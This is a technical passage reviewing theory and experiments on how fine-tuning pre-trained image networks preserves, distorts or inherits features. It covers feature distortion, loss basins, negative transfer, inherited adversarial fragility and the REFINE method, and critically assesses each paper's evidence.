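The two classifiers give the same answers on inputs like those in the fine-tuning set, but opposite answers on (1, −1). The second coordinate could stand for lighting that was the same in all the fine-tuning photographs but varies when the classifiers are used.

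Fine-tuning preserves the second weight of 2 whatever the true label of inputs like (1, −1), because the fine-tuning data contain no evidence about that weight. If those inputs are negative, the weight is useful prior knowledge, and the pre-trained classifier is right where the one trained from scratch is wrong. If they are positive, the weight causes an inherited error that training from scratch would have avoided.

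The first weight shows the opposite effect. Pre-training may have set it to 5 using millions of examples, but four new ones are enough to erase that value. Losing the old value helps if it was a bias and hurts if the fine-tuning set is unrepresentative. If a spurious feature varies in the fine-tuning data, those data alone determine its weight, however good the pre-training was. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore expected pre-training to help only with inputs outside the range of the fine-tuning data, and then tested this on real shifts.

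The theorem describes linear probing well if the pre-trained features h(x) replace x. But a linear probe normally starts from a random final layer, so the component that training leaves unchanged is random and unrelated to pre-training. The pre-trained knowledge is in the features, so studying how fine-tuning affects it requires a model with at least two layers.

### How a new final layer distorts good features

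Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse the smallest network of this kind. Its output is

f(x) = v·(Bx)

where the matrix B turns an input of d numbers into k features and v is the final layer. The output is a number rather than a class, and training minimises the squared error. The correct answer is v*·(B*x) for some ideal B* and v*. Pre-training has produced a B₀ that differs from B* by at most ε, apart from a rotation, but v starts at zero or at random values.

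As in logistic regression, the gradient for the feature extractor B is a sum of multiples of the fine-tuning inputs. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of those inputs but not the features of any input orthogonal to all of them. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. It causes errors because the final layer is applied to both the changed and the unchanged features but is trained only on the changed ones.

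The effect appears in a small example with two input coordinates and one feature. The pre-trained weights B₀ = (0.6, 0.8) are perfect and the correct final weight is 2, so the correct answer for any input is 1.2x₁ + 1.6x₂. The only fine-tuning input is (1, 0), with the answer 1.2.

Linear probing solves 0.6v = 1.2, which gives v = 2 and the correct output for every input. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 increases both v and the first entry of B until their product reaches 1.2, at v ≈ 1.02 and B ≈ (1.18, 0.8). The network's output is now correct on (1, 0), but on (0, 1) it is 0.81 instead of 1.6. Because the first entry of B also grew, the network could fit (1, 0) with v at only about half its correct value.

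These values follow from the rule that vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant when training steps are very small. In the example, v² minus the squared length of B stays at its initial value of −1, so the final layer cannot grow unless the features grow as well.

The general theorem gives a lower limit on the error at every moment of fine-tuning:

√(shifted error) ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ]

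The shifted error is the mean squared error on the shifted inputs, and σ measures how much those inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The angle θ is the largest angle between the pre-trained feature directions and the space orthogonal to the fine-tuning data. The vector w* combines v* and B* into one list of correct weights. The quantity φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²| measures how far the starting final layer v₀ is from the correct one.

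In the proof, inputs outside the fine-tuning data keep their original features, so low error on them would require v to come close to v*. A random v₀ is usually far from v*, and moving v that far would also change the features of the fine-tuning inputs by a large amount, causing errors on those inputs. The network must therefore make errors on one set of inputs or the other.

The theorem also requires that the fine-tuning inputs span fewer than d − k dimensions, that cos θ is above zero, and that the shifted inputs include directions missing from the fine-tuning data. Adding a third, unused input coordinate to the example above satisfies these conditions. If the shifted inputs vary equally in all directions, with variance 1, the theorem guarantees an error of at least 0.36, and the actual error is 0.79. If the pre-trained features are poor, ε is large and the lower bound is negative, so it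 places no restriction on the error.

The term φ suggests a remedy, which is to train the final layer alone before training the whole network. In the example, the probe gives v = 2, so the error on the fine-tuning input is zero. The second stage then has no gradient and does not change the features. Kumar and colleagues prove that this method works in general when the pre-trained features are perfect, but in that case the probe alone is also perfect. For imperfect features, they prove that full fine-tuning fits ordinary data better than a probe can. They prove no guarantee for the two-stage method with imperfect features, so the evidence for it there is experimental.

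### Experiments on feature distortion

Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten shifts. They started from a CLIP vision transformer for the four ImageNet shifts, and from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on unlabelled photographs with MoCo-v2 for most of the others. They chose the learning rates by ordinary accuracy and used the shifted images only for testing. The table gives accuracy in per cent on six of the shifts, along with the averages. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, STL has nearly the same classes, and CIFAR-10.1 is a close replica of CIFAR-10.

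| Fine-tuning data and shifted test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| 30 broad categories, tested on new subtypes | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| 17 animal categories, tested on new subtypes | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet sketches, tested on other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
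| Satellite images of North America, tested on Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Average of all ten shifts | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Average on ordinary test images | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |

Linear probing was more accurate than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which are close replicas of the original test sets. This fits the theory, in which distortion matters only for inputs unlike the fine-tuning data.

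The average gap of 7 points depends heavily on a few datasets. DomainNet, ImageNet-R (52.4% for full fine-tuning against 70.6% for probing) and ImageNet-A (27.8% against 45.7%) account for 60 of the 69 points in the sum of the ten differences. On the five other shifts where probing won, its lead was only 2.5 to 5.9 points. DomainNet is also unusual because full fine-tuning did worse there even on ordinary sketches (84.5% against 89.4%), perhaps because the training set had only about 20,000 images. Some of its large gap may therefore come from general overfitting.

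Early stopping does not explain the gap between full fine-tuning and linear probing. When Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose the stopping point and learning rate, which nobody could do in practice, average accuracy rose to 61.3% for full fine-tuning and 67.1% for linear probing.

On the 17 animal categories, full fine-tuning moved the features of ordinary test images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the features of ordinary images move more, but they moved only 13% more, whereas in the theory some features do not move at all. Polar bears and black bears share many visual patterns, so training on one also changes the features of the other. Probing first cut the movement to 0.0011 for ordinary images and 0.0009 for shifted ones. I take this as better support for the theory than the 13% difference, because the method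 the theory recommends both reduced the distortion and improved accuracy.

The theorem's conditions also matter in practice, because preserving features is only worthwhile if they are good. With an older pre-training method whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse, full fine-tuning on the animal categories beat linear probing on both ordinary images (96% against 92%) and shifted ones (71% against 66%). *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* describes distortion as a failure to update features orthogonal to the fine-tuning data, which emphasizes the features that stay the same. In the two-layer theory, the errors come from the mismatch between the changed and unchanged features, rather than from either alone.

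### Layers, weights and loss basins in deep networks

No formula gives what fine-tuning leaves unchanged in deep networks, so researchers compare networks before and after fine-tuning. Neyshabur and colleagues compared the features of the ResNet-50s whose clip-art errors were used to compute the κ values above. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how far the pairs of images that have similar features in one network also have similar features in the other. It runs from 0 for unrelated features to 1 for features that match up to rotation and scale. The table gives the values on chest X-rays, from the first layer to the last block of layers.

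| Pair of networks | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and pre-trained | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned and scratch | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Two scratch | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

On X-rays, the fine-tuned network keeps much of the pre-trained features near the input and almost nothing in the last block. Two networks fine-tuned on X-rays resemble each other more than either resembles the pre-trained network, so fine-tuning moved both in a similar direction. On clip art, similarity to the pre-trained network falls from 0.33 in the first layer to 0.15 in block 3, then rises to 0.50 in block 4. Clip art shows everyday objects, as ImageNet does, so features for whole objects may remain useful, whereas they are of little use for X-rays. This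 explanation is a guess, and the clip-art values are uneven (the similarity between two fine-tuned networks is only 0.12 in block 4).

The near-zero values for networks trained from scratch are surprising, because networks trained on photographs usually learn similar first-layer features. I therefore trust the ranking of the pairs more than the exact numbers.

Clip art is another case where different features led to similar errors. Two networks trained from scratch had a CKA below 0.01 in every layer, yet their κ was 0.77. So showing that features survived fine-tuning is not enough to show that errors did too.

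Neyshabur and colleagues also measured the straight-line distance between the weights of different networks.

| Target images | Two fine-tuned | Two scratch | Fine-tuned and pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Line drawings | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 |

These distances indicate how much of the change the target data determine. If two networks moved 157 units from the same starting point in unrelated directions, they would end up about 222 units apart (157 × √2). The two clip-art networks are 178 units apart, so if both moved equally far, they shared about 36% of their squared movement. The same calculation gives 31% for photographs, 37% for drawings and 64% for X-rays. The rest varies between runs, for example with the order of the training images and the random final layer.

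Fine-tuned networks often stay close to their starting weights, but X-rays are an exception here too. On the three DomainNet styles, networks trained from scratch moved three to four times as far from their starting weights as fine-tuned networks did. On X-rays, the fine-tuned network moved slightly further than the one trained from scratch.

Two sets of weights can be some distance apart and still belong to the same region of good solutions. To check this, Neyshabur and colleagues mixed the weights θ₁ and θ₂ of two trained networks in varying proportions,

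θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, with λ between 0 and 1

and tested the mixed networks. If accuracy falls sharply somewhere along the way, there is a barrier between the two networks. If it stays high, they lie in the same basin, a connected region of weights with low loss.

Two networks fine-tuned from the same weights had no barrier between them, meaning that error did not rise when their weights were mixed. Some mixtures were slightly better than either network, so weight averaging can correct some errors. Networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when they started from identical random weights. Networks fine-tuned on different DomainNet styles, such as photographs and line drawings, also shared a basin, or region of low error. Good starting weights therefore seem to determine the basin, and the target data determine where in it the network ends up.

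Two networks in the same basin can still make different mistakes. The two fine-tuned clip-art networks, for instance, disagreed on 8% of the images. If two networks gave the same answer on every image, mixing them would be unlikely to improve accuracy.

Another test is to return one part of a trained network to its starting weights and measure how much performance drops. Neyshabur and colleagues found that parts nearer the output were generally more sensitive, which fits the usual view that early layers are general and late ones specialised. However, the first layer was also critical on X-rays. This may be because even a general layer needs some adjustment, or because later layers come to depend on its exact values.

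### Where the linear theory stops applying

The orthogonal-component theorem guarantees that two nearby starting points lead to end points at least as close together, but deep networks have no such guarantee. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network, changed the copy's weights slightly, and trained both on the same images in the same order, so any difference at the end had to come from the initial change. When they changed a single weight in a small ResNet at the very start of training from scratch, the two networks ended up in different basins. The same change made after 0.5% of the training had a much smaller effect.

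Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning was far more stable than training from scratch. They pre-trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, then did the reverse. Larger and earlier changes to the weights produced larger loss barriers between the resulting networks, and networks with more pre-training tolerated more change. Fine-tuning was more stable from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 than in the other direction. On some tasks, longer pre-training made language models less stable.

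In these results, fine-tuned image networks share a basin when they have enough pre-training and ordinary amounts of randomness, but a large enough disturbance early in fine-tuning can still push a network out. The paper also notes that two networks without a barrier between them can perform differently on individual images.

The gradient argument still holds in deep networks, but only for one layer at a time. Each training step changes a layer's weights by multiples of that layer's inputs. In the first layer of a standard ResNet-50, the inputs are patches of 7 × 7 pixels in three colours, or 147 numbers. One image of 224 × 224 pixels supplies 12,544 such patches, which usually vary in all 147 directions, so training can change this layer's weights in nearly any direction.

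Greyscale X-rays are an exception. If a developer copies the same grey values into all three colour channels, the patches vary in at most 49 directions, and the part of each filter that responds to differences between colours gets no gradient. The fine-tuned network would keep the colour sensitivity it learned from photographs, but this would affect its output only on colour images.

Later layers take as input the features that earlier layers compute, and these features change during training. A direction missing at the start may appear later, so there is no fixed subspace to which the theorem could apply. The loss is also no longer convex, so different starting points can lead to different solutions even on the fine-tuning data.

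The theorem also fails under common training settings. Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every step, including those that get no gradient from the data. With the settings that Neyshabur and colleagues used for X-rays (a learning rate of 0.02, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0001 and 200 passes through 50,000 images), such a weight would shrink to about 46% of its original size. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, rescales the step for each weight separately, so its steps can leave the span of the inputs. In practice, then, the parts of a network that should stay fixed under the theorem usually do change, but less than the rest.

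### Parameter transfer in a non-linear network

*Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to a two-layer non-linear network that uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. Each input has two patches, one with a signal and one with random noise. The signal is y(u + v₁) in the source task and y(u + v₂) in the target task, where y is the label. Both tasks share the vector u, while v₁ is specific to the source task and v₂ to the target task.

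After training on N₁ source images, a share α of the network's filters passes to a new network, whose other filters start at random. The new network then trains all its filters on N₂ target images. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the noise levels in the two tasks and d the size of a patch. The theorem compares d with the quantity

T = [ α²N₁²‖u‖⁴/σ₁⁴ + N₂²‖u + v₂‖⁴/σ₂⁴ ] / [ α²N₁σ₂²/σ₁² + N₂ ]

The network's test error is close to the best possible if d is below a certain constant times T, but if d is above a larger constant times T, the error stays well above that level even though the network fits its training images. The numerator of T reflects how strongly the filters respond to the signal, and the denominator how strongly they respond to noise; inherited filters add to both. Setting α to 0 gives the condition for training from scratch.

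If one ignores the constants, a short calculation shows when inheritance raises T and so helps. Let r = ‖u‖²/‖u + v₂‖² be the common part of the target signal, between 0 and 1. Inheritance helps when

r² > N₂σ₁² / (N₁σ₂²)

Suppose the noise is equal. With ten times as many source images as target images, inheritance helps only if r exceeds about 0.32, and with equally many it does not help. The share α affects the size of the benefit or harm but not the break-even point.

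Yuan and colleagues prove that transfer makes the target network worse if the common signal is very weak. They attribute this to the large weights that source training produces, which amplify the noise in the target images while adding little useful signal. More or cleaner source data can make this worse, since both lead to larger weights. The mechanism resembles the two-weight example. The theory assumes that d is much larger than the square of the number of training images, so most of the noise in a new image lies in directions that fine-tuning never reached. But here the harm occurs on ordinary test images, with no deployment shift.

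Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons*, found a similar tipping point for a single-layer model in which the transferred weights stay frozen. They measure task similarity by ρ, the cosine of the angle between the correct weights of the two tasks. For squared loss without regularisation, transfer helps only if ρ exceeds a threshold. With two-class labels, four source examples per weight and two target examples per weight, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.81. The threshold falls with more source data and rises with more target data. If the target task has more data than the source task, transfer doesn't help, however similar the tasks are.

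Yuan and colleagues' experiments agree with the direction of their theory. In simulations with 1,000 source and 100 target examples, transfer reduced accuracy when the tasks had no signal in common. On real photographs, they transferred part of a ResNet-101 to a ResNet-34 trained to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy was 90.8% when training from scratch. With transfer, it was 94.2%, 96.9% and 97.2% when there was two, three and four times as much source data as target data. But they increased the source data by adding classes, so the gains may come as much from greater variety as from more images. The benefit also varied between designs. In a 20-class CIFAR-100 task with four times as much source data, transfer added 12 percentage points for the ResNet-34 but only about 2 for a VGG-13, an older convolutional design.

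## Errors caused by weak or misleading pre-trained features

Negative transfer usually refers to a whole task. *Bio-inspired fine-tuning for selective transfer learning in image classification* (2026) uses the term for a pre-trained model that hinders adaptation, making the result worse than training from scratch. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025), like the theories in the previous section, finds that this can happen once target data are plentiful. But pre-training can also raise average accuracy on a task and still cause mistakes on particular images. The higher average makes these mistakes easier to miss.

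A single feature can cause such a mistake. Suppose a network has to tell two similar bird species apart, and the first has a dark neck. The table gives made-up contributions to the first species' score minus the second's, for an image of a bird of the first species. The network classifies the image correctly if this difference is positive.

| Situation | Neck | Body shape | Bird feeder | Difference |
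|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-learned neck feature | +2.0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Barely learned neck feature | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Feeder linked to the other species | +2.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Neck feature upset by a tiny pixel change | +0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |

Fine-tuning could strengthen a weak neck feature, but it may not if body shape and colour already separate most of the training photographs. The loss is then low, and the gradient that would improve the neck feature is small.

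### Birds that only the network trained from scratch gets right

Yang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*, looked for errors caused by weak or misleading pre-trained features in CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species with 5,994 training and 5,794 test images. They compared a ResNet-50 fine-tuned from ImageNet weights with a network trained from scratch. The fine-tuned network was wrong and the network trained from scratch was right on 3.08% of the test images (about 178). These images make up about 14% of the fine-tuned network's errors, since its accuracy was 78.01%.

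Some of these errors would occur even if pre-training did no harm. In the clip-art experiment above, a second fine-tuned network was right on 4.2% of test images where the first was wrong. Yang and colleagues give no such baseline for the birds, and they do not report the accuracy of the network trained from scratch. If the two networks' errors were independent, a scratch accuracy of only 14% would produce the 3.08%. That figure could therefore include many inherited errors or very few, and the evidence for a specific cause comes from the paper's examples.

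The first example concerns a weak feature. Yang and colleagues blurred a bird photograph except for two patches showing the neck and tail, then searched for the images with the most similar features. The bird has a dark neck, but the five closest matches had colourful necks, whether the search used pre-trained or fine-tuned features. The network trained from scratch classified the blurred photograph correctly, but the fully fine-tuned and linear-probed networks did not. Yang and colleagues argue that ImageNet's broad classes rarely depend on the details of a bird's neck, so pre-training left this feature undertrained and fine-tuning relied on better-developed ones.

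In the second example, the misleading feature was a bird feeder. All three networks named the species correctly when only the head and tail of another bird were visible. When Yang and colleagues uncovered one more patch, which showed the feeder, the fine-tuned network and the linear probe gave wrong answers, but the network trained from scratch kept its correct answer. The researchers attribute the errors to a different kind of bird in ImageNet whose pictures often combine similar heads with feeders.

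The feeder example is the more convincing of the two because only one patch changed between the two tests. It shows that the patch caused the errors on this blurred image, but not whether the network learned to link the feeder with the species during pre-training or fine-tuning. Some species in the bird collection may often appear at feeders. A pre-trained network that already detects feeders could then learn the link during fine-tuning, while a network trained from scratch on about 30 photographs per species might never learn to detect feeders at all. In that case, the feeder detector would come from pre-training, but the false association would come from fine-tuning. The linear probe's failure is consistent with either origin of the link, since its final layer also trains on the bird photographs.

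The paper also includes heat maps of the areas that most affected each prediction. In one photograph, the network trained from scratch responded to the bird's feet and the fine-tuned ones to its body. In another, fine-tuning shifted the response to a reflection in the water. But these are all images that the network trained from scratch classified correctly and the fine-tuned ones did not, so they were bound to make pre-training look harmful. A similar search among the errors of the network trained from scratch could well find areas that mislead only that network.

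A few examples can show that a mechanism exists, but not that it explains most of the 178 errors. One could test whether it does by pasting the feeder patch into hundreds of test images, and test whether the link comes from ImageNet by pre-training again without the feeder pictures.

### Concept-wise fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called Concept-Tuning, which has separate parts for weak features and misleading ones. It operates on small image patches because a patch often shows a single visual concept, such as a neck.

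For weak features, the method finds the species that the network most easily confuses with the right one and compares the final layer's weights for the two. It picks the nine features whose weights differ least, since these do little to separate the two species. For each feature, it crops the 64 × 64-pixel patch where that feature responds most strongly. A matching step then pairs each patch with the most similar one in another photograph, so that necks are compared with necks. Let F be the features of a patch, P those of its partner from the same species, and N₁, N₂ and so on those of patches from other species. Training adds the loss

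−log [ exp(cos(F, P)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(F, Nₖ)/τ) ]

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for features that point in the same direction, and τ is a constant set to 0.07. The loss falls as patches from the same species become more alike and patches from different species less alike. One weakness is that a feature can have similar weights for two species because it is undertrained, but also because it is irrelevant, like the colour of the sky. The selection rule treats both cases the same way.

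For misleading features, the method treats the pre-training data as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together although neither causes the other. It uses a formula from causal inference called front-door adjustment:

p(y | do(F)) = Σ_z p(z | F) Σ_f p(f) p(y | f, z)

Here y is the label, z is a patch, and do(F) means setting the features by intervention instead of observing them. The inner sum averages the prediction for a patch over the overall distribution of features f, which weakens the link between the patch and its usual surroundings. Attention layers approximate both sums, and a penalty also limits how much information passes from the original features to the classifier. According to the paper, the approximation does not fully remove the influence of the pre-training data.

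The table gives accuracy in per cent. Bi-tuning is an earlier method that compares whole images in a similar way, and Concept-Tuning builds on its training recipe.

| Method | Birds, all training images | Birds, 15% of training images | Average of eight collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.01 | 45.25 | 86.56 |
| Bi-tuning | 82.93 | 55.83 | 88.14 |
| Concept-Tuning, weak features only | 84.86 | 58.15 | 89.91 |
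| Concept-Tuning, both parts | 85.02 | 60.70 | 89.99 |

Concept-Tuning beats ordinary fine-tuning on birds by 7 points, but Bi-tuning alone accounts for 4.9 of them. Adding the part that addresses misleading features to the part that addresses weak ones gains only 0.16 points with all the training images, but 2.55 points with 15% of them, or four to five photographs per species. This would be expected if misleading associations come from pre-training, because a few photographs provide little evidence against them. On photographs of skin lesions, the full method scored about the same as ordinary fine-tuning (86.01% versus 86.07%).

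The errors that Concept-Tuning was designed to remove also became rarer. The share of bird images that only the network trained from scratch classifies correctly fell from 3.08% to 2.74% with Bi-tuning and 2.27% with Concept-Tuning. The drop with Concept-Tuning is 26%, but total errors fell by 32%, so these images make up slightly more of the remaining errors than before (15% against 14%). Concept-Tuning clearly improves the classifier, but these results are not evidence that it removes inherited errors in particular.

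Other results in the paper support the broader idea that fine-tuning has to change some pre-trained features. L2SP, a method that penalises weights for moving away from their pre-trained values, cut bird accuracy from 76.51% to 64.55% for a network pre-trained without labels using SimCLR. With ordinary supervised pre-training, it made almost no difference (78.44% against 78.01%). Kumar and colleagues' experiments showed that preserving features helps only if the features are good. ImageNet features may be poor at fine distinctions between bird species.

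### Fragile features

A feature can also be accurate on ordinary photographs but react strongly to changes too small for a person to notice. A network that relies on such features is adversarially fragile, meaning that someone can make it fail by deliberately choosing these small changes. Random noise of the same size usually causes far fewer errors.

Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, compared ResNet-18 networks on six collections of photographs and a set of noisy letters they made. They tested each network on the original images and on copies with small harmful changes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

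| Images | Scratch, original | Scratch, altered | Linear probe, original | Linear probe, altered | Fine-tuned, original | Fine-tuned, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6 | 40.2 | 86.5 | 3.4 | 89.8 | 15.7 |
| NICO | 81.3 | 53.5 | 91.0 | 10.3 | 94.3 | 28.3 |
| Flowers | 61.3 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 8.2 | 92.0 | 27.9 |
| Cars | 74.5 | 53.6 | 41.9 | 0.1 | 81.3 | 18.6 |
| Food | 74.5 | 28.2 | 58.6 | 0.7 | 78.9 | 22.3 |
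| CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 57.3 | 78.5 | 0.0 | 95.5 | 1.3 |
| Letters | 100.0 | 99.9 | 59.6 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 2.9 |

Pre-training usually raised accuracy on the original images, but networks trained from scratch were more accurate on the altered ones in all seven collections. On the letters, which look least like ImageNet photographs, pre-training made the networks more fragile without raising accuracy on the original images. Full fine-tuning was less fragile than linear probing every time, so training the features on target images removes part of the fragility.

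The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter test with the same limit on the size of the changes. Across the six photograph collections, average accuracy on altered images fell from 48.1% to 7.8% for the networks trained from scratch and from 19.0% to 3.5% for the fine-tuned ones. Much of the apparent robustness of training from scratch was therefore due to the weaker test. Only the letters kept a wide gap, with 99.7% for training from scratch and 0% for fine-tuning. The researchers state that fine-tuned networks did worse by every additional criterion, but they did better in 2 of the 28 comparisons, including the stricter test on flowers, where they scored 11.4% and the networks trained from scratch scored 3.5%.

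Three experiments trace the fragile features to the pre-trained network. They use a single faint pattern that pushes a given network towards one class when added to almost any image. In the first experiment, the fine-tuned letter network's pattern for "A" looked like noise, yet the network classified the pattern alone as an "A" with 100% confidence. For the network trained from scratch, the corresponding pattern contained visible parts of the letter. In the second, the pattern for the finished fine-tuned network already worked at the start of fine-tuning, when the network could not yet have learned much from the target images. In the third, patterns computed from the pre-trained network alone greatly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but hardly affected the networks trained from scratch.

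That last result is good evidence that the fine-tuned networks inherited the weakness, because the patterns did not depend on those networks. A network fine-tuned from a second set of ImageNet weights would be a useful extra control. If the patterns harmed that network too, the weakness would come from ImageNet training in general rather than from one set of weights.

Changing the pre-training gives even more direct evidence. When Zhang and colleagues used a network pre-trained partly on deliberately altered images, accuracy on altered test images after fine-tuning rose in all seven datasets, for example from 15.7% to 75.4% on pets. But accuracy on the original photographs fell in most datasets, including from 81.3% to 61.9% on cars.

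The same distinction between linear probing and full fine-tuning appears in work on other pre-training methods. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared one ResNet-50 pre-trained with labels and seven pre-trained without. The four that were most accurate on altered ImageNet images were also the top four after linear probing on new tasks. With linear probing on these tasks, the accuracy of the best network, MoCoV3, fell from 80.5% on original images to 40.3% on altered ones, while that of the network pre-trained with labels fell from 74.6% to 31.2%. After full fine-tuning, the difference in robustness between the two kinds of pre-training narrowed considerably.

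*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) studied inherited weaknesses on a larger scale, in 352 classifiers built from 21 families of pre-trained networks. According to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis covering the same research, knowing only the pre-trained network a classifier was built from reveals nearly as much about its fragility as full access to the classifier.

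### Network size and the difficulty of pre-training

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network relies on fragile features when it is too small for its pre-training task or when the task is too hard. They fine-tuned five networks of increasing size and averaged the results over all seven collections. Accuracy on altered images rose from 16.7% for the smallest network to 29.6% for the largest, while accuracy on original images rose only from 90.2% to 93.0%. This agrees with their hypothesis, but they compared only fine-tuned networks, and larger networks might be less fragile even when trained from scratch.

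To vary the difficulty of pre-training, the researchers used either ten animal classes from ImageNet or the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images each. They considered the ImageNet task harder because it requires more visual detail. After fine-tuning on pets, the network pre-trained on ImageNet scored 75.9% on original images and 17.0% on altered ones, while the network pre-trained on CIFAR-10 scored 62.9% and 26.5%. Results on NICO, which also contains animals, showed the same trade-off.

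These results are weak evidence about the effect of task difficulty. CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 pixels, so the two sources also differ in how much fine detail a network can learn to use. Fragile features may depend on that detail whether the task is hard or easy. Comparing easy and hard labels for the same images would separate the two explanations.

The paper also measures how steeply features change in response to small changes in an image:

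steepness = average over images of the largest ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

Steepness is the sum of the changes in all the features between an image x and an altered copy x′, divided by the largest change to any pixel value. On the letters, features learned from ImageNet had a steepness of 367.4, compared with 32.9 for features learned from the letters themselves, so a given small change could move the ImageNet features about eleven times as far. The steepness values also depend on the scale of the features, so their ratio is only a rough guide to fragility.

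### Adding new features beside the pre-trained ones

Fine-tuning tries to repair poor features by changing the same weights that hold the good ones. Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, instead keep the pre-trained features fixed and train a small second network alongside them. A new final layer receives both sets of features. In the simplified version that they analyse, the output is

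g(x) = u·r(x) + v·h(x)

where h(x) is the list of fixed pre-trained features, r(x) is the output of the new network, and training sets r and the weights u and v. If v is zero, this is a network trained from scratch. If u is zero, it is a linear probe. The combined model can therefore represent both alternatives, and the cost of having both is that training must fit more weights.

Xu and colleagues call the method REFINE and prove an upper limit on its expected error beyond unavoidable noise. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with the new network's size chosen well, the limit is

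ρ^(2d/(2β+d)) · n^(−2β/(2β+d)) + p/n

Here n is the number of target examples, d the number of values in each input, p the number of pre-trained features, and β the smoothness of the correct function. The quantity ρ measures the size and irregularity of the part of that function that the best linear probe leaves unexplained. If the pre-trained features are excellent, ρ is near zero and only the small term p/n remains. If they are useless, the error still shrinks at the standard rate for training from scratch. This implies that, in the worst case over a family of target tasks, REFINE's error is no larger than that of the better of training from scratch and linear probing, again up to constants and logarithms.

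The proof applies to squared error for a numerical output, not to classification. It assumes that the correct function and the part of it that the probe leaves unexplained are both smooth, and that training finds the weights with the lowest possible training error. It also assumes that the test examples come from the same distribution as the target training examples, so the guarantee does not cover deployment shift. The guarantee is about average error, so REFINE can match the average error of a network trained from scratch and still fail on images which that network gets right.

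The limit is also too loose to predict error on real images. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has d = 3,072 values. With β close to 2, the first term shrinks as n^(−1/769), so halving it would take 2⁷⁶⁹ times as many examples. The theorem is more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how many images a project needs.

Xu and colleagues pre-trained convolutional networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with various deliberate faults, then adapted them with 4,000 correctly labelled images. LoRA, one of the methods they compared, trains small additions to the pre-trained weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

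| Fault in the pre-training data | Scratch | Linear probe | LoRA | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of labels flipped at random | 56.1 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| 80% of labels flipped at random | 56.6 | 19.5 | 22.9 | 56.6 |
| Labels swapped between similar classes, plus image noise | 56.5 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 58.7 |
| Very few images of some classes | 56.4 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 56.5 |

With 80% of labels flipped, the pre-trained features were nearly useless. The linear probe got 0% accuracy on its worst class, while REFINE got 36.9% on its own worst class and matched training from scratch overall. With swapped labels, REFINE beat both the linear probe and training from scratch, so the features that harmed the linear probe still helped REFINE.

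However, REFINE did not always avoid negative transfer. In a transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, it scored 54.4%, against 56.6% for training from scratch. With small transformers on CIFAR-100 and swapped labels in pre-training, it scored 14.9%, against 16.2%. These losses are consistent with the theorem, which allows for constant factors and assumes perfect training, but they show why users should still train a network from scratch for comparison.

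The experiments do not include full fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether REFINE is better than fine-tuning alone. The closest substitute, LoRA, restricts how far the weights can change. Full fine-tuning might recover much more from bad pre-training because it can change every feature. Full fine-tuning also reduced adversarial fragility compared with linear probing in all seven of Zhang and colleagues' collections. REFINE, however, leaves the fragile features in place, and its final layer may still use them.

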